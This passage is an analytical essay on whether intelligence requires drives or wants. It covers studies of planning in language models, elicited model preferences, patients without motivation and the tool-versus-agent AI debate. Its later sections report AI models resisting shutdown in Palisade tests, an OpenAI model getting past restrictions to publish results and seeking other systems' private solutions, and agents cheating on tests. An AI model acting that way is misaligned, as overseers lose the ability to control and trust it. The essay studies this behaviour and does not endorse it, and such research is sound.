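Some striking evidence of planning comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant that had been trained further after learning to predict text. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its activations already represented "rabbit" before it began this second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful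 habit", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as the rhyme. They could also make the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a representation of that word.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ability in 23 open models, both pretrained models and versions trained further to follow instructions. At the end of the first line, they added the average difference between a model's activations after lines with one rhyme sound and after lines with another. The second line then usually took the new rhyme about as often as the model had rhymed correctly before. To check whether the rest of the second line prepared for the rhyme, they removed the first line and the second line's final word and had the model fill in the ending. All the models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance, and the effects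 were generally stronger in the versions trained further. So pretraining can produce some planning of this kind, and further training seems to increase it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans a word only if its representation of that word causes it to write both the word and earlier words that allow it to follow. The main experiments used Qwen-3 models that had all been trained further after their initial training. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". Of the five sizes analysed in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably wrote "an" when it should have. Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

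The same models planned their couplets much less. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the features for one rhyme sound with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can then easily predict "accountant". A model that had to continue from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, would be under more pressure to plan. Larger models seem to prepare more. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the difference between probes' accuracy in predicting the rhyme at the line break and at the following word was 0.11 for the smallest Gemma-3 model and 0.38 for the largest.

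A predictor doesn't need to want a rhyme in order to plan one. A poet who means to end on "rabbit" chooses earlier words that lead up to it, so an accurate predictor of poets needs to represent the intended rhyme. A researcher on the LessWrong page *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* makes a similar point about "an astronomer", where the model has to represent the coming noun in order to predict "an". The model computes the plan, but the plan belongs to the simulated author. One could check this with a collection of couplets by someone who tries to rhyme and always fails. A model with its own wish for rhymes would keep supplying good ones, while a model that only predicts the author would learn to miss them too. Even a real wish for rhymes would be a preference about text and wouldn't imply a preference about anything outside the poem.

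### Stable preferences of the model's own

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure what language models value in "Utility Engineering" (2025). They mostly studied chat models, which had all had further training. They repeatedly offered a model two outcomes, such as a sum of money for the model or a number of lives saved in some country, and asked which it preferred. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their formula, the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

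Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is how much that utility varies from one choice to another, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one point higher and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, and the formula fitted those choices better. Some of the implied values were alarming. For example, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries far more than lives in others. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

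Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised this kind of method in "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025). They found that surveys of language models' values are very sensitive to small changes in design. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country largely disappeared when the model could also answer that it had no preference. It seems that GPT-4o was sometimes just picking, like the shopper with the identical tins. Random picking wouldn't explain why choices become more consistent as models improve, but a better model might simply play a more consistent character. A chat model answers questions about its preferences as the Assistant, so the utilities may belong to that character.

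A better test would look for the same preferences in text where the Assistant isn't speaking, as Marks and colleagues did with coin tosses. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads meant a simple probability problem about dice, which is among the tasks this model most prefers, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability, but the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, reversing heads and tails in half, and the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it liked.

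Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 by further training a pretrained model. When Marks and colleagues ran the same test on that pretrained model, it typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The preference therefore came from the later training, not from learning to predict. In the finished assistant, the preference affected words that were supposed to be the user's and made a prediction about a coin less accurate, as one would expect if the preference belonged to the predictor.

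The Assistant's traits may instead have spread to everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to expect stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the coin decide what a human poisoner will work on, in a text where no AI appears. If the model still favours the dice problem, it can't be because it expects the Assistant to get what it wants. If it favours the poison, it is probably predicting stories in which the main character gets what they want. Traits that had spread from the Assistant would be harder to distinguish from a preference of the model's own, and if they affected every text in the same way, there might be little difference between the two.

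The result for the pretrained model shows only that it lacked the finished assistant's tastes. It might have had other preferences that nobody tested. To look for them, researchers could compare a pretrained model's probabilities with what follows in text it has never seen, and check whether its errors favour particular outcomes. Some errors of this kind could arise without any preference. For instance, a model trained on too many novels might predict too many happy endings in the news. To rule out such errors, researchers could borrow the test of Kenton and colleagues, changing what the model's outputs cause and describing the change in the text. If the errors then shifted to keep bringing about the same outcome, regardless of who was speaking in the text, that would be good evidence that the predictor itself had a goal.

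## Whether thinking needs a drive

Even if no test ever finds a goal in a pretrained model, someone could reply that the model doesn't really think, and that anything that does must have a drive. The last step of the argument then becomes a claim about minds in general, including those of people with unusual brain injuries and of imaginary creatures.

### What definitions of intelligence assume

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on a survey of existing definitions to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this definition among the closest to a consensus. If we accept it, nothing without goals is intelligent, so half of the last step is true by definition.

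Their formula shows where the goals come from. An agent with policy π has intelligence

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where μ runs over all computable environments and V is the total reward that the policy can expect in each. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Each environment hands out its own rewards. A system with a high score has to find out what earns points and then do it, which is goal-directed behaviour by most tests, but it needs no aim that it carries from one environment to the next.

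Legg and Hutter argued in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences if it had no objective. But someone else can supply the objective by asking a question. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that Hutter's framework extends Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of universal induction, which deals only with passive observation. Solomonoff's ideal predictor assigns a probability to whatever comes next but has no actions or rewards, so it earns no credit under Legg and Hutter's formula, however well it predicts.

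François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Skill is only the result of intelligence on this definition, so the giant table that plays perfect noughts and crosses has skill but no intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills. That idea probably doesn't reduce to achieving goals either. So we need a reason other than a definition to think that minds must have drives.

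### Choosing what to compute

One such reason is that no real thinker can think about everything. A chess player can't follow every line of play, so something has to select which to examine and when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this in 1991, called rational metareasoning, which treats a computation as a kind of action. In a simplified form that looks only one step ahead, the value of a computation c is

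VOC(c) = E[value of the best decision after c] − value of the best decision now − cost(c)

where E is the average over the possible results of c. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, a thinker should stop and act once no further computation has a positive value.

Suppose the bank forecaster puts the chance of a run at 60%, and a minute spent analysing the bank's loans would either raise that figure to 90% or lower it to 30%, with equal probability. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast of 60% earns 0.52 points on average, one of 90% earns 0.82 and one of 30% earns 0.58. The analysis would therefore raise the expected score from 0.52 to 0.70, so it is worth doing if the penalty for a minute of computing is less than 0.18 points. Adding up the same column of figures again would probably change nothing, so it isn't worth even a small penalty.

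A system can select computations without valuing them, so a defender of the argument can't assume that the forecaster must *value* some computations more than others to get anywhere. Long division prescribes every step in advance, and a standard language model runs through the same layers for each word, whatever the question. A program can even choose computations at random, though *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that this performs worst. The same paper explains that choosing computations optimally is intractable, and that programs which choose them only by their immediate benefit can still beat programs that do no metareasoning.

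At some point a thinker must follow a procedure without having compared it with the alternatives, because working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the thinker had to value that one first, and so on, it would never begin.

The engineers can also do the comparing beforehand. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Devika Subramanian look for the best program that a given machine can run, without requiring each computation to be the best one. The best program for a small machine might read the loan book before the press cuttings every time. Its designers prefer that order, but the program just follows it. Alternatively, the newspaper can say that it needs a figure within a minute.

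A program that actually estimates the value of its computations has a goal, because it selects them for what they lead to. But the goal may be only an accurate answer with a reasonable amount of computation, and it ends once the program has answered. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies the theory to AI agents that operate computer programs, points out that performing more computation is not an objective in itself. The paper also warns that gathering evidence may require acting on the environment. A forecaster that could telephone depositors to ask about their plans might frighten them. Similarly, an active inference agent seeking information might publish odd figures to see what happens. This is a good reason to limit how a forecaster can collect evidence, but it doesn't show that a forecaster that can't make such calls has a drive.

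### Having something at stake

Enactivists, who understand minds as something living beings do rather than as information processing, think that things have meaning only for a being that must keep itself going and can fail. In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson discusses bacteria that swim towards sugar, a molecule that is food only for something that has to eat. On this view, the forecaster's "60%" means something only to its readers, because a bank run is neither good nor bad for the forecaster.

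"Defining Agency" (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, defines an agent as a system that sets itself apart from its surroundings, is a source of its own activity, and regulates that activity by a norm of its own. For a bacterium, the norm comes from the need to stay alive. A thermostat fails the last condition because people decide its target temperature.

Enactivism seems to explain well why organisms care about anything, but it is much less clear that it explains thinking. Someone who has lost all interest in staying alive can still follow a proof or see why a joke works. An enactivist can reply that the person's body still maintains itself, and that the person learned what words mean while leading an ordinary life. But the enactivist must then explain what the body's maintenance contributes to following the proof, besides supplying the brain with blood. If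 it contributes nothing else, the theory explains what it takes to be alive without explaining what it takes to think.

Even if the enactivist view were correct, it would do little to support the argument that intelligence requires drives. Enactivists would say that the bank forecaster neither thinks nor wants anything because it has nothing at stake, but it could still be right about banks nine times out of ten. Someone who fears that a very capable forecaster will manipulate depositors must assume that skill comes with drives, and on the enactivist view a machine can be very skilled and have no drives.

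### Reasoning without being able to decide

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio used his patients' cases to argue that reasoning goes wrong without emotion. A man he called Elliot had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he could spend an afternoon considering how to sort some documents, and his career, savings and marriage collapsed. Another patient, offered two dates for his next appointment, listed reasons for and against each for almost half an hour. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once.

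Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that past rewards and losses leave behind bodily reactions that mark options as promising or dangerous and so help narrow the choice. His group tested it with a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task, described in *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* (2022). Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay $100 a card, but occasional losses lead to a net loss of $250 over ten cards. Decks C and D pay $50 a card and lead to a net gain of $250 over ten. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes kept preferring A and B. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025), the patients' skin reacted to wins and losses, as other people's does,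 but they didn't develop a skin reaction before drawing, which would help tell good decks from bad.

There are several reasons to doubt this interpretation. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players closely in 2004 and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so they may not have needed a bodily hunch. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks start well, so players must first learn to like them and then change their minds. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with this damage did about as well as healthy people. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (2007) gives payoffs in which every $50 loss in deck C comes with a $50 gain, so no card from it leaves the player poorer. Someone might choose deck C for that reason, without any sense of the long run.

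Even if Damasio is right, the man with the two dates had not stopped thinking, since he produced reasons for half an hour. In Russell and Wefald's terms, he kept going long after further computation had stopped being worth the time. A rule such as "take the earlier date if you can't decide within a minute" would have solved his problem as well as an emotion would have, and Damasio's suggestion solved it immediately.

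### People who think when someone asks

Other patients provide stronger evidence that thought is possible without a drive. In 1981, the neurologist Dominique Laplane described a man who had become almost completely inactive after a wasp sting damaged his brain. Neurologists now call the condition auto-activation deficit, among other names. It usually follows damage to both the left and right basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help turn motives into action. In 1989, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported eight patients with such damage who had lost their drive but kept their intellect. In a 2006 paper, Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois classed the condition as the most severe form of apathy, and stressed the contrast between what these patients do on their own and what they can do when prompted.

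*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes in the basal ganglia, he would sit silent and motionless in front of his neurologist until the first question. He usually answered briefly and very appropriately. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had thought of nothing. In seven years he never once began a conversation, and he never seemed bored, anxious or depressed. A retired police officer with similar damage didn't ask for food even after more than 24 hours without any. A young woman whose parents left her on a bench in the morning was still there after sunset.

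In *Empty mind*, Bernard Baars (2002) retells further cases from Laplane and Dubois. One man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move. The man stung by the wasp could still play high-level bridge when someone got him started. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who stopped swimming, sank to the bottom of his pool and calmly realised that he was drowning. He swam up only when he saw his daughter coming to save him.

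These people do not think perfectly well. The professor's memory and concentration were intact, but in a test that requires discovering the rule for sorting cards, he failed to find even the first rule in 50 attempts. Scientific American mentions that patients pass intelligence and memory tests *as long as* the examiner keeps urging them on. Habib notes that in some cases a prompt doesn't work at all.

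Perhaps, then, the missing drive and the weaker thinking are a single injury. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed a patient who had both problems, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart had stopped after an overdose. They tested him 15 and 36 months afterwards:

| Measure | 15 months | 36 months | Typical healthy score |
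|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with visual patterns | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| Verbal intelligence | 79 | 84 | 100 |
| Words recalled without a cue | 15 | 13 | 39 |

Over the same period, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He began going shopping and choosing films to watch, though he still needed help to plan anything complicated. His drive returned without much change in his thinking, so the two seem to depend on partly different circuits. Riveros and colleagues also cite one patient who had lost only self-activation and another who had lost only the ability to plan and control their thinking. Such cases are rare, and brain injuries usually affect more than one function, but these cases are evidence against the view that thinking and drive are the same thing.

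### What the prompt supplies

One objection is that the question itself gives these patients a drive to think. An experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, *Disconnecting force from money*, helps to narrow down what a prompt does. Thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit and thirteen with Parkinson's disease squeezed a handgrip. When the researchers told them how hard to squeeze, both groups responded alike. The researchers then offered different sums of money for squeezing harder. The patients with auto-activation deficit showed as strong a skin response to the money as the others did, but they squeezed no harder for a large sum than for a small one. They seem to have registered that the money was worth having without this affecting how hard they squeezed, although instructions did affect it.

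So the prompt can't just be a reminder of something desirable. In some cases it supplies a goal, as when an examiner sets a problem. The man at the lawn mower apparently had a goal already and needed something to get him started. In bridge, the prompt supplies very little. The player has to work out for himself what his opponents probably hold, compare possible plays and choose the one most likely to win tricks. He has a goal during the game and ranks cards by how well they serve it, yet he would not have sat down to play without being asked.

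The cases don't rule out that a question prompts some remaining wish, perhaps to be polite. When Mr M rescued himself, he seemed to be doing more than obeying. But if the wish exists only while someone is asking, it is not a drive.

A more serious objection is that all these patients learned to think when they still had drives. Perhaps a mind needs a drive to acquire its abilities, if not to use them. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence for this. The patient, KD, aged 41, had a normal IQ, but after two small strokes he lost his job and didn't bother to claim unemployment benefit. In one test, he had to look at a target when a traffic light on a screen turned green. Faster responses earned much more money, but looking too early cost 10p, so earning well required anticipating the light.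 Healthy people made 42% of their eye movements early enough to count as anticipation, and their rate rose from about 31% to 45% as they learned the game. KD's rate was 8% and hardly changed. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, his rate rose from 14% to 43% within one session. Later, on another drug that acts like dopamine, he became more motivated and more sociable.

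On Legg and Hutter's definition, KD was less intelligent before the drug, since he earned 14p a trial and healthy people earned 18p. It seems more natural to say that he was equally intelligent but less interested in the money. People evidently learn some things by caring about rewards, but that is only one way to learn. Gradient descent adjusts a forecaster's weights whether or not anything in the forecaster responds to the loss as a reward, so a machine can acquire a skill without first having a reason to want it.

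There is also a little evidence that mental activity can start without a drive or a prompt, though this activity is far from reasoning. In *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, researchers woke thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit from the stage of sleep in which people dream most. Four reported dreams, compared with 92% of healthy people, and two of the four had completely or partly blank minds by day. The dreams were short and contained no emotion. The researchers suggest that the brainstem sets off simple images by stimulating the cortex.

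### Minds that can't act and minds that don't care

These patients are still human, and they may have desires that no one has noticed. Thought experiments avoid that difficulty. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the weather. They have sensations, thoughts and desires, and may long for the sun to come out, but they have no ability or disposition to move or speak.

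Strawson was arguing against the view that a desire is a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most widely held theory of desire, and gives the example of Nora, who wants tea because she is disposed to get herself some. If the theory is right, the Watchers' longing for sun isn't a desire. One could defend the theory by saying that the Watchers would act if they could. But Milligan points out in *Whimsical Desires* that if we make the conditions that trigger a disposition broad enough, everyone with a desire will count as having a disposition to act, whatever they are like. Ordinary people also have desires they can do nothing about. For example, someone reading a soldier's letters from a war long past may hope that he came home.

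The Watchers, then, have preferences but no goals, since they produce no outputs that could serve one. They also have no drive, because their longing doesn't push them towards anything. So a mind can have preferences without having goals or a drive. The bridge player has a goal during the game but no drive to play, so a mind can also have goals without a drive.

Strawson gave the Watchers an interest in the weather, so they don't show that a mind could lack preferences too. But we can imagine a Watcher without that interest. It still expects rain when it sees dark clouds, and thunder after lightning. If no thunder comes, it revises its view of how far away the storm is. It thinks rain is more likely than sunshine but doesn't prefer either.

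Some philosophers would deny that the indifferent Watcher has beliefs. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account on which desire is whatever works with belief to produce action. If belief is likewise whatever works with desire to produce action, a creature without desires has no beliefs either. Owens (2014) defends a broader view, on which to have a belief or a desire is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. On that view, the Watcher can have beliefs, since it draws conclusions from what it sees and gives them up when the evidence changes.

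It is harder to say what the creature would think about. Countless conclusions follow from seeing a dark cloud, many of them trivial, and a creature that cares about nothing has no reason to draw one before another. But a fixed habit could take it from clouds to rain, just as a fixed procedure can choose the forecaster's computations. Or someone could connect it to a loudspeaker that reads out its expectations, and ask whether it will rain tomorrow. The creature could then answer without wanting to. Farmers could use its answers to plan their harvest, even if a philosopher who reserves the word "belief" for beings with desires would call what the loudspeaker reads out something else.

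## Whether skill at long tasks requires wanting

Perhaps long projects need a drive but short answers do not. It is fairly easy to imagine a creature that answers farmers' questions about the weather without caring about the harvest, but harder to imagine one that runs a farm for a year, through a drought, a broken tractor and a strike, without caring whether anything grows.

### Getting back on course

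Nate Soares argued for a version of this claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). A long project involves bringing about an unlikely outcome in a large, partly unseen world. No system can foresee every obstacle, so it has to notice each one, find a way past it and return to the same target, which it wouldn't reliably reach if it kept switching to new ones. Soares calls this behaviour wanting "in the behaviorist sense". An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals.

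Recovering from surprises can greatly improve a system's chance of finishing a long project. Suppose a project has 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of a surprise that ruins the plan. A system that gives up at the first surprise finishes 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of such projects. One that gets back on course 19 times out of 20 finishes about 90%.

Soares adds a second claim, for which he says he offers even less argument. A system needs *some* target to do well on long tasks, but it needn't be the one its makers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Their invention of contraception showed that they had never been pursuing the spread of their genes as such. Soares expects an AI to pursue a similar mix of things that went along with success in training, so that anyone who tried to shut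 it down would be an obstacle to its getting them.

The first claim is nearly true by definition, as Soares says. Unlike coherence arguments, it doesn't depend on theorems about complete preferences. But it establishes only a goal, not a drive. A builder can keep a project going through storms and late deliveries, then never think about it again once the house is finished. To show that skill brings drives, one would need to show that the persistence exists before anyone sets the task, or continues after the task is done.

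### Asking what to do next

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a system can be good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. One can test this by asking about Y instead. If the system answers equally well, it is using general knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes, and whoever writes the question controls the target. Language models could already suggest ways round obstacles when asked. Christiano thinks arguments about dangerous AI need more than this ability, because they assume that people can't control what the AI wants.

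In reply to a similar point, Soares argued that the world is too chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. Even in chess, no adviser can list all the moves to play at the start, because the list would have to cover every possible reply. A useful adviser must keep taking in new information and working out what to do about it, and he thinks calling such a system an adviser offers little reassurance. But one can ask the adviser again after each surprise, and it isn't obvious why being asked many times would give it wants that it lacked when asked once.

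Whether skill at long tasks requires wanting may depend on how the model is trained. Another participant in the discussion imagined training a model on a six-month project by having people rate how promising each hour of its work looks. Such a model might learn to take steps that the raters find promising without ever coming to care how the project turns out. It might also do worse than a model trained on final results, though training on six-month results would be very slow and expensive.

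Christiano thinks a system that earns high reward in many different settings is likely to want reward, or something reliably correlated with it, and that this becomes more likely as systems become more competent. But he doesn't think the length of the task matters much. On his view, a model trained by reward on a million short puzzles might want something, while a model that guides a long project one question at a time might not.

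Some long tasks may also need less persistence than others. One commenter accepted Soares's argument for planning, where events keep interfering, but doubted it for design. An engineer could give an AI the specification for a rocket, build a prototype from its answer, see what was missing and write a better specification. The AI would produce each design in one go and wouldn't need to care whether the rocket flew. But designers usually try an idea, see it fail and try another, so design also involves overcoming obstacles, on a smaller scale. A network with enough training might not need this trial and error for problems like those it has seen, but this seems less likely for problems unlike them.

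Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked for predictions that could distinguish Soares's theory from its rivals, and offered his own. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges would prefer to a random bookshop novel at least half the time. If so, he was 85% confident that systems about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. He expected most agency to come from scaffolds, ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its answers. The prediction about tool-like systems is the important one, but Turner admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. Results from today's best agents can't settle it either, because companies have trained them with far more reinforcement learning than was used for GPT-4.

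### Where the system ends

Soares's defenders have a good reply to Turner and Christiano. Even if the model wants nothing, the model and its scaffold together may keep returning to a target, which is all Soares meant by "wanting".

Suppose a central bank writes a short program that sends each morning's news to a language model, asks which announcement would best keep depositors calm, and publishes the answer. When a rumour spreads, the next announcement addresses it. When the bank's website fails, the model suggests the radio. The program and model together pursue calm despite these obstacles. They even have something like a drive, since they do this every morning without a new request. But if someone changes "keep depositors calm" to "frighten depositors", they may pursue panic just as skilfully, with the same model weights.

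The right boundary depends on the question. Depositors should worry about the whole combination, because that is what affects them. For the claim that no intelligence lacks drives, the boundary around the model matters more. Nearly all the intelligence is inside it, and the target is in a line of code outside it. One could insist that the line of code is now part of the mind, but then the mind's drive is something that any programmer can read, edit or delete. (Bengio and colleagues' plan for a disinterested predictor relies on keeping the two apart.)

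This division holds only if the model serves either target equally well. A finished chat assistant would probably refuse to help start a bank run, or might help badly. A refusal would be evidence that later training had given the model, or at least the character it plays, something like a preference. So we can't assume that the scaffold supplies all the wanting, and we have to test this by changing the instructions and seeing what stays the same in the model's behavior.

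### Tool AI and agent AI

This dispute is older than language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for overlooking "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who is free to ignore it. An agent would also drive the route. Karnofsky thought that a very advanced AI could also just display its results, and that this would be much safer than acting on them.

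The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave two replies in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016). The first was that a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so companies that remove that person will outcompete those that don't. The second was that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and which computations to perform will learn and think better than one that only receives what people give it.

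Drexler supported Karnofsky's position with a different argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could reach superhuman ability in every field as a collection of services, each with a limited task. Some of these services could develop better AI, so even rapid progress wouldn't require a single agent with goals of its own.

Gwern's economic prediction has held up best. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and companies compete to sell these agents. Early language models were much like the tool Karnofsky described, which showed that it was possible, but developers soon connected them to software that acts on their answers.

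Today's agents mostly take on a limited task, finish it and stop, as Drexler expected AI services to do, although a few general models do the work he expected of many specialised systems. Gwern's other claim, that acting makes a system more intelligent, looks plausible now that reinforcement learning has made models so much better at mathematics and coding. But a system's goal of choosing good computations can end once it has produced the answer.

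### Resisting shutdown

If skill brought a drive for self-preservation, capable models should resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains a theorem Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 about when an agent would do so. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its project if it keeps running and no chance if someone presses the shutdown button. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. Its chance of finishing is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% if it leaves the button alone and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if it interferes. Under Thornley's assumptions, any agent that prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one will interfere.

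One of these assumptions is that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has meddled with the button. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat it, but his preference changes once his owner objects. Similarly, an agent could be eager to finish a project and still stop when asked.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested real models. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over "literally any other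 instruction", Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%. (Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives about 90% for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions, so the exact set-up may matter a great deal.)

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the same test and traced the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Clarifying the instructions shouldn't remove a standing wish to survive. According to Thorstad, the resistance also vanished when the researchers told models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should alarm a model that wants to survive.

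However, Chin mentions that Palisade found more resistance when models learned that they would never run again. These results may be compatible, since a more capable replacement could finish the problems, while a permanent shutdown might leave them unfinished. Researchers could test this by telling some models that they will be deleted but another system will complete their work, and others that they will be preserved but their work will be abandoned. A model that wants to survive should resist in the first case, and one that only wants to finish the task should resist in the second.

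Nearly all these tests give the model its goal in the prompt. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which adds shutdown requests to ordinary software tasks, has the same limitation and warns that a model might resist more strongly for a goal it had acquired in training. So the experiments support Omohundro's argument that having goals leads to self-protection, at least where instructions are unclear, but they provide little evidence that skill creates the goals.

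In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of self-preservation, deception and other properties that might make AI hard to control. They asked whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would generalise to real use. They judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not of how likely the property is. No study scored highly on generalising to real use. The studies covered models only up to mid-2025, so the review can't rule out stronger tendencies in the much more capable models of late 2026.

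### Persistence in newer models

The clearest support for Soares comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had trained a model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their restricted environment, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, its user told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the task instructions said to publish them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and published them there. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve.

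As Soares predicted, a model that was better at long tasks treated a safety measure as an obstacle. But the goal of publishing came from the task's instructions, not from a purpose of the model's own. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them compliant for longer. This suggests that part of the problem was forgetting what the user had forbidden, which is different from wanting something else. Taking other systems' solutions fits Soares's second claim better, since getting an answer accepted usually coincides with solving the problem but doesn't require it.

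In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The three withdrawn preprints had a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. With no one prompting it further, it had to recover from dead ends by itself. That counts against the idea that people or scaffolds must supply all the persistence. It doesn't suggest a drive, because the model took each problem from a prompt. And since a proof is more like a design than a plan, these results are little evidence about projects in which the outside world interferes.

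### Cheating and skill

Researchers have also measured how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with a test instead of doing the work. If models wanted to pass the test more as they became more skilled, the most capable ones should cheat most. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, doesn't show this pattern. Its researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty is considerable (for Claude Opus 5.5, also at 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%), but it is too small to explain the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models and the other two.

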